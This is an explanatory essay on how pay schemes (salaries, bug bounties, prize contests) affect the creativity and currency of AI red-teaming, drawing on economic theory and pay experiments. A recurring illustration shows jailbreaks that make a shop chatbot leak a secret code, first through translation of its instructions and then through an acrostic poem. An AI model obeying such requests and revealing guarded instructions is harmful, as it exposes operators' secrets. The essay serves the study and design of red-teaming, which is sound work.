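# Red-teaming incentives: do paid outside testers search more creatively and keep AI safety tests current?

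## Who tests AI systems and what they are paid for

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which was using the term by the 1960s when it modelled Soviet behaviour. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers now use it to look for harmful outputs, leaks of private data and ways around a model's safeguards. Some testers are the developer's employees, while others are contractors, contest entrants, academics or hobbyists.

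One claim about red-teaming is that outsiders who are paid for what they find are more creative than a developer's own staff or unpaid volunteers, and that their tests stay more up to date. Being more creative here means finding more failures of an unfamiliar kind. Staying up to date means continuing to test as models and defences change, so that the tests fit the system in use. The two parts of the claim need separate evidence, because a contest might produce many strange attacks in one month and nothing afterwards, while a salaried team might run the same unimaginative checks on every release.

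Suppose an online bookshop tells its chat assistant to keep a staff discount code secret. A tester asks for the code, and the assistant refuses. She then asks it to translate its instructions into French, and the translation includes the code. Her request is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. The shop adds a rule against translating the instructions. A week later, another tester asks for a poem whose lines begin with the characters of the code, and the assistant writes it.

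### Ways of rewarding testers

The bookshop could reward these two people in several ways.

| Arrangement | What earns the reward | Usual testers |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Time in the job, whatever turns up | In-house staff |
| Hourly or project contract | Hours worked, or an assigned project finished | Specialists, crowdworkers |
| Piece rate | Each attempt or conversation completed | Crowdworkers |
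| Bug bounty | Each valid flaw, under a standing offer | Outsiders whom the programme admits |
| Prize contest | Being best or first within a set period, from a fixed pool | Contest entrants |
| Reputation only | No money; credit, interest or public benefit | Volunteers, academics |

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works on AI red-teaming, of which 38 cover testing by people and the rest cover automated methods. The incentives for people ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

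Developers can also combine these arrangements. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. The developer uses two pools of testers. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty hunters earn money only when they get the model to fulfil a harmful request. The paper also warns that testers may grow bored and stop looking for new attacks, and it proposes dropping contractors who do much worse than their peers. Because the example is hypothetical, it is not evidence that the combination works.

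Contrasting "paid" testers with "in-house" testers is misleading because in-house testers are paid too. A salaried employee and an outside bounty hunter differ both in how they are paid (for time or for results) and in whether they work inside the company. A developer could separate these two factors by giving its own staff a bonus for each finding or by hiring outsiders at an hourly rate, but the usual comparison includes neither arrangement. If the bounty hunters do better, the reason may be the reward, or it may be that they did not build the system and do not share its builders' assumptions.

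There are reasons to expect the second difference to matter even when money plays no part. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, suggested that people who did not develop a system may find it easier to adopt an attacker's skills. They also valued in-house expertise, because AI systems vary so much in their properties and risks. Insiders may also have weaker motives. The example safety case points out that testers who hold shares in the developer stand to lose if their findings delay a release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* raises the related worry that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release.

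*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of red-teamers, argues that hiring by the project lets developers recruit a more varied group of testers, who can then find more unexpected failures. If so, the gain comes from who is recruited, and paying per finding may not add to it. The paper also notes that such contracts often leave testers without an employer's mental-health benefits. Persistent stress can limit creativity, but the paper leaves to future research whether better support would lead to more inventive red-teaming.

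### From software bounties to AI bounties

The case for paying outsiders comes from software. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies were at first in conflict with the independent researchers who found flaws in their products. Two practices eased the conflict. Under responsible disclosure, the researcher tells the company first and gives it time to fix the flaw before the public learns of it. Under a bug bounty, the company pays for the report.

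An organiser's decisions about scope and triage also shape how bounty hunters search. A programme's scope is the kinds of findings it will pay for. The bookshop, for example, might pay for leaks of the discount code but not for rude replies. Triage means sorting incoming reports into valid ones, invalid ones and duplicates, then ranking the valid ones. A duplicate reports a flaw that someone has already reported, and it usually earns nothing. If forty people submit the French translation, probably only one will be paid. This gives bounty hunters some reason to look where others have not, though only within the scope.

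*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, raised the idea of extending exploit bounties to AI. An appendix on "AI-specific exploit bounties" lists open questions about whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer their own, and whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where a vendor would not or could not, as with open-source software that has no company behind it. The appendix also leaves open who should carry out red-team exercises and how to give them an incentive to do so.

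Two years later, the 2020 report, which had 59 authors, recommended that developers pilot bias and safety bounties. A safety bounty is a bug bounty for harmful behaviour by an AI system rather than security flaws in its software, and a bias bounty pays for evidence that a system treats groups of people unfairly. The report argued that people with no tie to a developer had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society organisations had played a key part in exposing biases, and academics had contributed too. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, had uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. The report suggested that users would take more problems straight to the developer if the developer listened and paid, and cited as partial evidence the many millions of dollars that software bounties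 had already paid out. Those payments show that people respond to such offers, but not that bounty hunters find different things from employees.

Brundage and colleagues hedged the recommendation heavily. They wrote that bounties would not be enough to ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair. Some properties are hard to discover even with a reward, and there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. They also warned against perverse incentives. For example, badly specified bounties could draw people into the wrong work and so damage the supply of talent. They left open how much to pay for flaws of different severity and how to evaluate submissions, among other questions. They wanted a way to report problems that existing metrics do not capture well, which a programme with a narrow scope would tend to reject.

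The original bounty proposals were meant to increase scrutiny of AI systems, because outsiders had little reason to look for flaws. They presented bounties as an addition to internal red teams and did not predict that bounty hunters would be more creative or more up to date. The 2021 follow-up took the same position. It mentioned an early trial, in which Twitter offered bounties in July 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm, and stressed that developers remain responsible for finding flaws before release. The claim that paid outside testers search more creatively and keep safety tests current therefore goes well beyond the proposals it grew out of, and it needs its own evidence.

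### How to measure creativity and currency

Creativity in testing means novelty, or how much a finding differs from those already known. Researchers can measure novelty in at least three ways, which may give different results.

The simplest method is to count new classes of failure. In the bookshop example, the French translation and a later Spanish one belong to the same class, while the poem belongs to a new one. The count depends on how finely the person counting divides the classes. A single class for "tricks that change the form of the answer" would include both the poem and the translations.

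Measuring a new attack's novelty by its distance from earlier ones avoids the need for a fixed list. A computer turns each attack into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how far the new attack is from the nearest earlier one. The calculation is easy to run and repeat, but gibberish is also far from every earlier attack, so the result means little unless someone first confirms that the attack works. The measure can also mistake a change of topic for a change of method. For example, the translation trick inside a pirate story may score as far from the original, even though a human reader would recognise it at once.

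Expert judges handle such cases better. They score each finding for originality, preferably without knowing who found it or how the tester was paid. Their time is expensive, and they may disagree or undervalue a kind of attack that none of them has seen.

Attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, doesn't measure how many different methods a tester finds. If translating a request into French works, a tester who sends that translation a hundred times will have a high success rate but only one method. The bounty hunters in the example safety case are allowed to take the harmful requests in any order and look for the easiest. That suits the paper's purpose of putting an upper limit on risk, but it rewards a success with an old method as much as a success with a new one.

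Coverage is the share of the important ways a system can fail that testing has examined. It differs from novelty because a new attack may reveal more about one risk and nothing about others. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail, so in practice testers measure coverage as a share of the risks someone has listed.

Natural measures of whether tests are current include how soon anyone tests again after a change to the model or its safeguards, what share of the tests in use were created after that change, and whether the developer retires tests that no longer provide useful information. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* mentions a collection of 38,961 attacks, gathered from crowdworkers for Anthropic and released to help others test their models. A fixed collection like this records what attackers tried at the time. A newer model that resists all of these attacks may have become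 safer, or its developer may have trained it against them. An old test can still be worth running to check that an old flaw has not come back, but it should not count as evidence about new attacks.

Paying testers is only part of keeping safety tests current. After someone reports the poem trick, somebody at the bookshop still has to turn it into a test and run it on the next version of the system. Otherwise, a programme might receive new reports every week while the developer keeps running year-old tests.

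### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Bounty hunters and in-house staff usually differ in many ways besides pay, and any of these differences could explain a gap in what they find. The differences can be large, as in the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, which were run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the organisers of the DEF CON hacking conference.

Testers who differ in skill also tend to differ in how much time they get. Crowdworkers and people recruited at a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while accounts of two of the exercises mention red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. The short sessions affected what people looked for as well as how much they found. Testers with little time kept returning to risk areas where harmful outputs were easy to get, and harder areas may have gone completely untested. From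 the results alone, a reader might wrongly blame the pay scheme for the effects of too little time.

Access and tools matter in the same way. The crowds could reach the models only through a programming interface, while experts sometimes received versions without the safety guardrails. A tester with such a version can learn what the model can do before working out how to get past its defences. A tester with automated attack software can try thousands of wordings while another types them by hand.

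A larger group of testers can find more flaws simply because it has more people. Suppose each of five employees has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, and each of 200 outsiders has a 2% chance. If they search independently, the chance that at least one employee finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. For the outsiders it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, whether or not anyone is paid. Independence is a generous assumption, since testers who swap tricks online will tend to search the same places. Even so, a comparison should give findings per person, per hour and per dollar as well as in total. Readers often can't work out findings per dollar, because none of the six exercises disclosed its complete costs.

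Bounty seekers and volunteers both select themselves, but for different reasons. A bounty attracts people who think they can win it, some of whom may already have a working attack when they sign up. Those who try and fail may leave no record, so a developer cannot calculate a success rate from the reports it receives unless it also logs failed attempts.

The instructions testers receive may also affect their results. In an experiment in their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues had an AI attacker launch 22,500 attacks on five models, using 45 versions of red-teaming instructions adapted from five that real organisations had given to people. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very exactly led to higher success rates than those in between. Success rates were also higher with instructions that included examples and lower with those that explicitly defined harm, but the five originals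 differed in several ways at once, so other differences could explain these results. The study used a machine attacker and measured success rather than novelty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. However, a bounty's published rules also serve as instructions, and they are seldom the same as those given to employees.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of pay is to randomly assign testers from one pool to different pay schemes and give them all the same time, access, tools and instructions. This design doesn't settle whether outsiders search differently from insiders, because researchers can't randomly assign testers the experience of building the model. Existing exercises are less useful for that question than they could be, because none of the six that Feffer and colleagues examined used a crowd of outsiders with open-ended instructions and ample resources. That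 group would be the most useful comparison for a well-funded internal team.

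## What economic theory predicts about paying for discoveries

Economists have long studied how people divide their effort when an employer pays for some results and not for others. Four kinds of model are relevant to red-teaming, although economists built them with schoolteachers, executives, chemists and software bugs in mind. Each model leaves out something that matters when the target is an AI system, so its predictions may not fully apply.

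### Paying for what is easy to count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who divides her attention between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers can raise the scores by drilling basic skills, but that leaves less time to teach creative thinking and other things the tests do not measure.

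In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured output. The worker dislikes risk, so the employer has to compensate her for the part of her pay that depends on luck. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

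Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, so the best rate for the measured task falls as the employer values the unmeasured task more.

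In one version of the model, the worker can move effort freely between the tasks, and the job has no value unless she does some of the unmeasured one. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no incentive pay, even if she does not mind risk. This result depends on workers being willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and not caring how they split their time within that amount. They therefore split it as the employer wishes. A salaried red-teamer would explore or run routine checks, whichever her manager asked for.

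It is easy to count a red team's successful attacks but hard to measure how much it explores unfamiliar failures. The model predicts that a programme that pays for each success will get more successes and less exploration.

The effect can be large even when the programme pays extra for novelty. Suppose the bookshop pays $50 for each working variant of a known attack, such as a Spanish version of the French translation trick, and $500 for a new class of failure. (A bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference had tiers of $50 and $500, but the times and success rates here are invented.) A variant takes half an hour, and the shop accepts 80% of them, so a tester expects $40 per half hour, or $80 an hour. A search for a new class takes ten hours and succeeds 10% of the time, so she expects $50 per search, or $5 an hour. She earns the most by spending all her time on variants. To make searching for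 a new class equally worthwhile, the shop would have to pay $8,000 for one, because a 10% chance of $8,000 over ten hours is worth $80 an hour.

Even $8,000 may be too little for someone who needs a steady income. She would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding nothing in ten searches, which take 100 hours. If she spent those hours on variants, she would earn about $8,000, give or take a few hundred dollars.

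Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. For example, the bookshop could buy at most five variants from each tester. A tester would reach that cap after about three hours, having earned $250. After that, searching for a new class would be the best-paid work the shop offered, even at $5 an hour.

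She could also leave. If she can earn $30 an hour elsewhere, the shop must pay $3,000 for a new class to keep her. That is $5,000 less than it would need to pay without the cap, because the reward has to match her outside earnings instead of what she could earn from easy variants. But a cap makes triage harder, because a tester's pay depends on how finely the staff divide the classes. If the classes are too narrow, testers will present old tricks as new ones to collect the higher reward.

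The same paper suggests that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hardest to measure to another, with weaker ones. For red-teaming, that would mean bounties for failures that anyone can verify, such as a leaked code, and salaries for open-ended exploration. This is close to the opposite of the claim that paying for results makes testers more creative. But the recommendation assumes that novelty is hard to measure. If expert judges can score it reliably and cheaply, an organiser can pay for it directly.

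### Paying for exploration that usually fails

Another reason exploration is hard to reward is that most of it fails. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can succeed or fail in each of two periods. In each period she can shirk, use a known method, or try a new one. The new method starts with a lower expected chance of success, but one success raises that estimate above the known method's. The employer sees whether she succeeded but not what she tried.

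Suppose for now that pay plays no part and the tester wants to succeed as often as possible. Let p be the known method's chance of success, and let q be the new method's expected chance after one success. Trying the new method is worthwhile if its initial chance is at least p/(1 + q − p). If the translation trick works half the time and a new trick that has worked once would then work 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. A new trick that meets this threshold is worth trying first even if it will probably fail, because a success gives the tester a better method for next time.

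The threshold falls if the discovery can be used for more periods or by a whole team. A red team that shares its methods therefore has more reason to explore than a bounty hunter who works alone and keeps her methods secret.

The employer must write a contract that makes exploration worthwhile for the worker too. If the employer wants her to keep using the known method, it can pay for success in each period. The best contract for exploration rewards success only in the second period, and in some cases it also pays for failure in the first.

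The reason is that the known method is more likely to succeed early, so a bonus for early success encourages the worker to stay with it. An early failure can be a sign that she tried something new. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Payment for failure also makes shirking more attractive, so the contract needs a substantial reward for later success.

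By contrast, an ordinary bounty pays soon after a success, pays nothing for failure, and usually promises the tester no income next month. Manso found that a series of short-term contracts works as well as a long-term one for getting people to use a known method, but costs the employer more when the goal is exploration. If the new method takes sufficiently more effort than the known one, short-term contracts cannot get people to explore at all.

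A worker who dislikes monotony may explore even under a short-term contract, so a bounty hunter who is tired of translations may still try poems. Immediate payment for success also discourages exploration less when a programme refuses to pay for known methods, because its testers then have little reason to stay with them.

In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but can also push people towards familiar methods. The example safety case's proposal to drop contractors who do much worse than their peers could therefore either help or harm exploration. Timely feedback also matters, because a tester who waits six weeks to learn whether her submission was accepted cannot tell whether to develop the idea. A retainer of several months, with a bonus for what the tester finds towards the end, would be closer to Manso's contract. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay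 that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation.

### More contestants, less effort from each

The models so far concern a single worker, but a public contest may have thousands of entrants. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, asked how many people a sponsor should admit when it offers a prize for the best solution. In routine engineering problems, the quality of a solution depends on expertise and effort. In design problems, such as creating a logo, it depends on effort and the sponsor's taste. In trial-and-error problems, nobody can tell whether an idea works without trying it.

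Red-teaming most resembles trial and error. In the model's equilibrium, each of n entrants makes A(n − 1)/(n²c) attempts, where A is the prize and c is the cost of an attempt. With a prize of $10,000 and a cost of $10 per attempt, two entrants would make 250 attempts each, or 500 in total, while ten entrants would make 90 each, or 900 in total.

| Entrants | Attempts by each | Attempts in total |
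|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 990 |

Each entrant makes fewer attempts as the field grows, because the chance of winning falls. The total number of attempts still rises but never passes 1,000, the number the prize money would buy. Earlier economists had recommended admitting as few as two contestants to keep effort high. Terwiesch and Xu showed that if the sponsor cares only about the best solution, open entry is better for design and trial-and-error problems.

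A larger field of entrants can also bring in a wider range of expertise. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study of 166 scientific problems posted on InnoCentive, a company that runs contests for other firms, which found that success was related to attracting specialists with diverse scientific interests. This argument is the best theoretical support for the view that outsiders widen a search, but it depends on who enters rather than how the sponsor pays them.

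The model assumes that in trial-and-error problems, people learn nothing from one attempt that helps with the next, so 90 attempts by one person are worth the same as one attempt by each of 90 people. This fits red-teaming badly because testers do learn as they go. For example, a chatbot's refusal may show which word triggered it. Some attacks also need a long conversation. If a contest divides the work among many people who each try only briefly, they may miss attacks that require this learning or a long conversation, even as the total number of attempts rises.

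The sponsor's aim also differs from that of a developer who wants wide coverage. The sponsor would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, while the developer needs to hear about the second-worst and tenth-worst flaws as well as the worst. In the trial-and-error model, the best design gives the whole prize to the winner, which would leave a tester with a minor but unfamiliar flaw little reason to write it up.

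*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (Körpeoğlu and Cho, 2018) corrects a mistake in Terwiesch and Xu's analysis of contests whose entrants differ in expertise. Terwiesch and Xu had concluded that everyone works less when more rivals enter. Körpeoğlu and Cho found that some of the most expert entrants may work harder, because a larger field is likely to contain a stronger runner-up whom they have to beat. They therefore found that open contests are the best choice in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu had suggested.

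### Unpaid duplicates

Bounty hunters compete with one another too, because duplicate reports usually earn nothing. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a bounty programme in which each tester decides whether to search, knowing how much her own time is worth. If she searches, she has a fixed chance of finding each flaw. When several testers find the same flaw, a random draw decides who gets the reward.

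If all n testers search and each finds the flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One person then receives the reward, and everyone is equally likely to be that person, so each tester expects a share of

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

The formula also holds when the programme pays the first finder, as long as the testers are equally fast. With ten testers, paying the first finder affects easy flaws very differently from obscure ones.

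| Expected share of the reward | Easy flaw (p = 0.5) | Obscure flaw (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Programme pays every finder | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Programme pays one finder | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Refusing to pay for duplicates cuts the easy flaw's value to a tester by 80% and the obscure flaw's by about 20%. This makes the obscure flaw relatively more attractive, but the easy flaw still pays two and a half times as much on average if both take the same time and carry the same reward. The programme would also have to pay about two and a half times as much for the obscure flaw to send these ten people after it.

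The calculation changes if testers must choose one flaw to look for. A tester who is alone in looking for the obscure flaw expects 0.05 of the reward. If 20 people are already looking for the easy flaw, the next person to join them expects slightly less than that, so she does better looking for the obscure one. A large group of testers might therefore spread out when a small group would not. But testers need some idea of what the others are doing, and they can learn little about that if the bounty program keeps its reports secret.

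A programme open to the whole public can still miss flaws. In the model, people join only while the expected reward covers their costs, so the budget limits how many take part. If a search takes at least $500 worth of each tester's time and the rewards total $10,000, no more than about 20 people will join on average. If each of those 20 has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, they will all miss it about 36% of the time.

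### Planting flaws on purpose

Gersbach and colleagues proposed that the organiser get more from a small budget by planting an artificial bug and paying whoever finds it. The bookshop, for instance, could give its assistant a dummy discount code that is easier to extract than the real one.

Planting a flaw helps because testers can't be sure of earning the reward for a real one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and a lone tester would find it half the time if it did. Each dollar of reward for it is then worth 25 cents to her on average. A dollar for a planted flaw that she is certain to find is worth the full dollar, so it draws more people into the search, and they may also find real flaws.

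Gersbach and colleagues give an example with two testers, whose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The real flaw has the probabilities just given and is worth 2 to the organiser, whose budget for rewards is 0.5. Without a planted flaw, each tester has a 12% chance of joining, and the organiser's expected gain after paying rewards is 0.088. If the organiser puts about two-fifths of the budget on a planted flaw, the chance of joining rises to 22% and the gain to 0.111, about a quarter more. One planted flaw is enough to achieve this. With a budget of 16/17 or more, planting a flaw no longer helps, because the reward for the real flaw can attract enough searchers by itself.

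The model's weakness is its assumption that testers choose only whether to join, and that everyone who joins automatically has a chance of finding every flaw. In practice, a tester might extract the dummy code, collect her money and leave. The planted flaw would then take time away from the search for real ones, as the variants did from the search for new classes.

Planted flaws could still help the organiser monitor a programme. The organiser knows the flaw is there, so the number of people who report it gives some idea of how many are searching and how far they have got, which reports of real flaws alone do not. Triage staff could also give priority to people who have found the planted flaw. Gersbach and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 25% of the reports sent to major software bounty platforms were valid. They also suggest that new planted flaws might revive interest in an old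 programme. To keep testers' trust, the organiser can publish an encrypted description of the planted flaw at the start and reveal it at the end.

### The ZEW proposal for a red-teaming market

Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in their April 2024 paper, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*. They were responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks but left the details to later codes and standards.

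Their policy brief separates four roles. The developer supplies the AI model and pays for the testing. An independent organiser recruits the other participants and provides the platform. Red-teamers attack the model, and validators decide whether each output is unwanted and how severe it is. Validators have to consider the context, since an invented event may be fine in a short story but harmful in political news. The red-teamers' rewards rise with both the harm and the novelty of what they find.

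According to the brief, developers often ask red-teamers to judge their own success. Under pay for results, that would let testers approve their own bonuses. Independent validators remove this conflict. They also address the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified, because an organiser can pay for novelty once someone reliable is measuring it. However, the brief does not explain how to measure novelty or how to weigh it against harm, and those choices would decide whether testers look for new classes or produce variants of known ones.

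Rehse and colleagues compare the developer's payments to what companies pay for financial audits. Each successful attack would cost the developer money, giving it a reason to find and fix flaws beforehand. They also suggest that regulators could require further tests at regular intervals after release, since AI models keep changing. Regular tests would do more to keep testing current than a reward scheme alone, because they wouldn't depend on a tester taking an interest.

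The proposal's payment rule conflicts with its stated goal. The goal is to measure how much money or skill it takes to make a model misbehave, which means finding the working attack that requires the least. Rewarding novelty steers testers away from that attack if it is already known. If the translation trick still works in five minutes but earns nothing, the programme could report that the assistant is much harder to break than it is. The organiser would have to run the known attacks separately.

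### Predictions that data could refute

Most of these predictions are about changes an organiser could make to an existing programme, so organisers could test them by comparing results before and after a change, or between randomly assigned groups.

| Change to the programme | Predicted result | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay per successful attack, with no condition on novelty | More reports, but a smaller share in new classes | New classes grow as fast as total reports |
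| A cap on payments for variants | More time on new classes among testers who stay | Those testers spend no more time on new classes |
| A retainer with a late bonus, in place of immediate pay per success | More failures early and more new classes later | No increase in new classes |
| More entrants for the same prize | Fewer attempts per entrant, more in total | Total attempts fall |
| No payment for duplicates | Less clustering on easy flaws, above all in large crowds | Reports cluster as much as before |
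| A planted flaw in a bounty with a small budget | More testers join and find more real flaws | Testers collect the planted reward and find no more real flaws |

Researchers can't test most of these predictions with accepted reports alone. They would also need records of hours and failed attempts, and they would have to define what counts as a new class before seeing the results.

The theory is less useful for predicting whether tests stay current, because none of the four models includes a target that changes during testing. The duplicate rule does suggest that a bounty should attract the most effort soon after an AI system is updated, since the update may create easy flaws that nobody has claimed yet. Effort should then fall as testers use up the easy finds. If reports do not rise after updates, either the updates create few easy flaws or testers are not responding to the reward in this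 way.

Paying in-house staff a bounty for each finding would also test whether pay explains how outside testers search. In the models of Holmstrom and Milgrom and of Manso, the choice between familiar and unfamiliar work depends on the contract, so employees should shift their effort in the same direction as outsiders on the same terms. If the two groups still search differently when they have equal skill, time and access, pay is unlikely to be the reason.

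## Experiments on pay and creative work

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on pay and performance since the early 1970s, mostly with students. Money made people more inventive in some experiments and less inventive in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers paid for, how much they paid and how closely they defined the task.

### Paying only for later results

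Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's theory with a computer game in which each player runs a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In every round the player chooses a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager recommends a recipe that has worked in the business district and says he never tried selling anywhere else. The best location is the school, but a player who moves there must change at least two other choices to match the profits of the old recipe.

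The researchers randomly assigned 144 people to three pay schemes. They measured exploration mainly by how often a player left the business district.

| Pay scheme | Early rounds spent elsewhere | Players at the school in the last round | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11 to 20 only | 82% | Over 80% | 111 francs |

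Players paid only for their later results explored the most and made the highest profits in the game, although they received less pay on average than the other two groups. Players on a fixed wage also explored, but less carefully. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other groups, and only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid for later results.

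The experiment provides strong evidence for the advantage of the late reward, but weaker evidence that a fixed wage works better than ordinary profit-sharing, because a gap that large between those two would appear about 9% of the time by chance.

Ederer and Manso also tested the threat of dismissal. Two more groups received the late reward, but their game would end after ten rounds if their profits fell below a threshold that they could reach without leaving the business district. In one of these groups, dismissed players received a severance payment. Among players who were not dismissed, 65% of that group ended at the school, compared with 45% of the group without severance. This gives some reason to worry about the example safety case's threat to drop weak contractors, at least where contractors can keep their place with routine attacks.

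Players might have taken the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, the researchers showed 70 people both performance-based schemes and rolled a die to assign each person one of them. People with the late reward were still more likely to end at the school (69%, against 39% with the other scheme).

A second experiment is more relevant to red-teaming because it varied the odds of success. Thirty people played a two-round game about prospecting for gold. One mountain paid out half the time. The other was either rich and always paid, or poor and never did. When the second mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the late reward, but only 9 under ordinary performance pay. When the chance was 5%, hardly anyone tried it under either scheme, and 17 people on the late reward did nothing in the first round. At those odds, the employer's expected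 profit was higher with ordinary performance pay, at about 76 units compared with 59 for the late reward.

Searches for a new class of failure may succeed even less often than that. If so, delaying the reward would not be enough to make people explore, and an organiser would have to pay much more for a discovery or pay people for the time they spend looking. But the game understates the practical value of rare discoveries, because a player has only one round to use what she finds.

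Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the late reward. Ederer and Manso cite several studies that link tolerance for failure with innovation, including one by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso on whether research funding that tolerates early failure leads to more creative science. But they warn that such studies may show only a correlation.

Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry listed it as ongoing in March 2026 and gave no results, so the evidence for the original finding still comes largely from one research team.

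### When a small payment is worse than none

A bounty programme with a small budget has to decide whether to offer a token reward or none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that a token reward can be worse than none. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test of reasoning and computation. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for attending, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft lists every student's score.

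| Pay per correct answer | Average correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

They found a similar pattern when pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs brought in 239 shekels on average. Pairs paid 1% of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs paid 10% brought in 219.

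The statistical evidence that small payments do harm is weak. If a small payment made no difference, gaps this large would appear about 9% of the time in the test and 10% of the time in the collection. Much of the gap came from people who barely tried. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the 30 unpaid pairs. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out the lowest results, the differences between no pay and small pay were no longer statistically significant. But leaving out those results may hide the effect, because an insulting offer could do harm by making people give up. Among the ten best pairs in each group, those on 1% still collected less than the unpaid pairs, at 316 shekels against 439.

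Neither task required originality. The researchers chose test questions on which scores would depend mostly on effort, and the charity collectors could raise more money mainly by knocking on more doors. The experiments therefore measured effort rather than inventiveness. The "unpaid" students in the test also received a flat fee, so they resemble salaried staff more than volunteers. The charity collectors are the better comparison for volunteer red-teamers.

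People who set the pay may not expect a small payment to worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers in the test, and 46 chose to pay 0.1 shekel per answer out of their own earnings, even though that payment led to worse work on average in the results above.

In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the test scores and found that they varied more within pay groups than between them. The largest gap between the middle-ranked students of any two groups was 13 correct answers, while scores within each of the two best-paid groups ranged from 16 to 50. They concluded that ability mattered more than pay. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the gap between typical students against the gap between the best and the worst. The middle half of the 1-shekel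 group spanned 13 answers, the same as the largest gap between groups. Rydval and Ortmann also had no separate measure of ability, so some of the spread may reflect effort. Even so, the result shows why a comparison of pay schemes needs testers of equal ability.

### Does payment crowd out interest?

Money might backfire, according to psychologists, because someone who enjoys a task may come to see it as something she does for the money and lose interest in it for its own sake. This is called crowding out. In the classic experiment, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe, Edward Deci (1971) let students play with a puzzle in three sessions. He paid one group for solving it in the second session. In the third, when nobody was paid, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students he had never paid.

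Deci's experiment looked at what happens after the pay stops. A bounty could increase testing while it runs but leave fewer people willing to test for free after it closes. Gneezy and Rustichini instead measured performance while the pay was on offer. They suggested that once anyone mentions money, people treat the task as a paid job and judge whether the pay is worth the effort.

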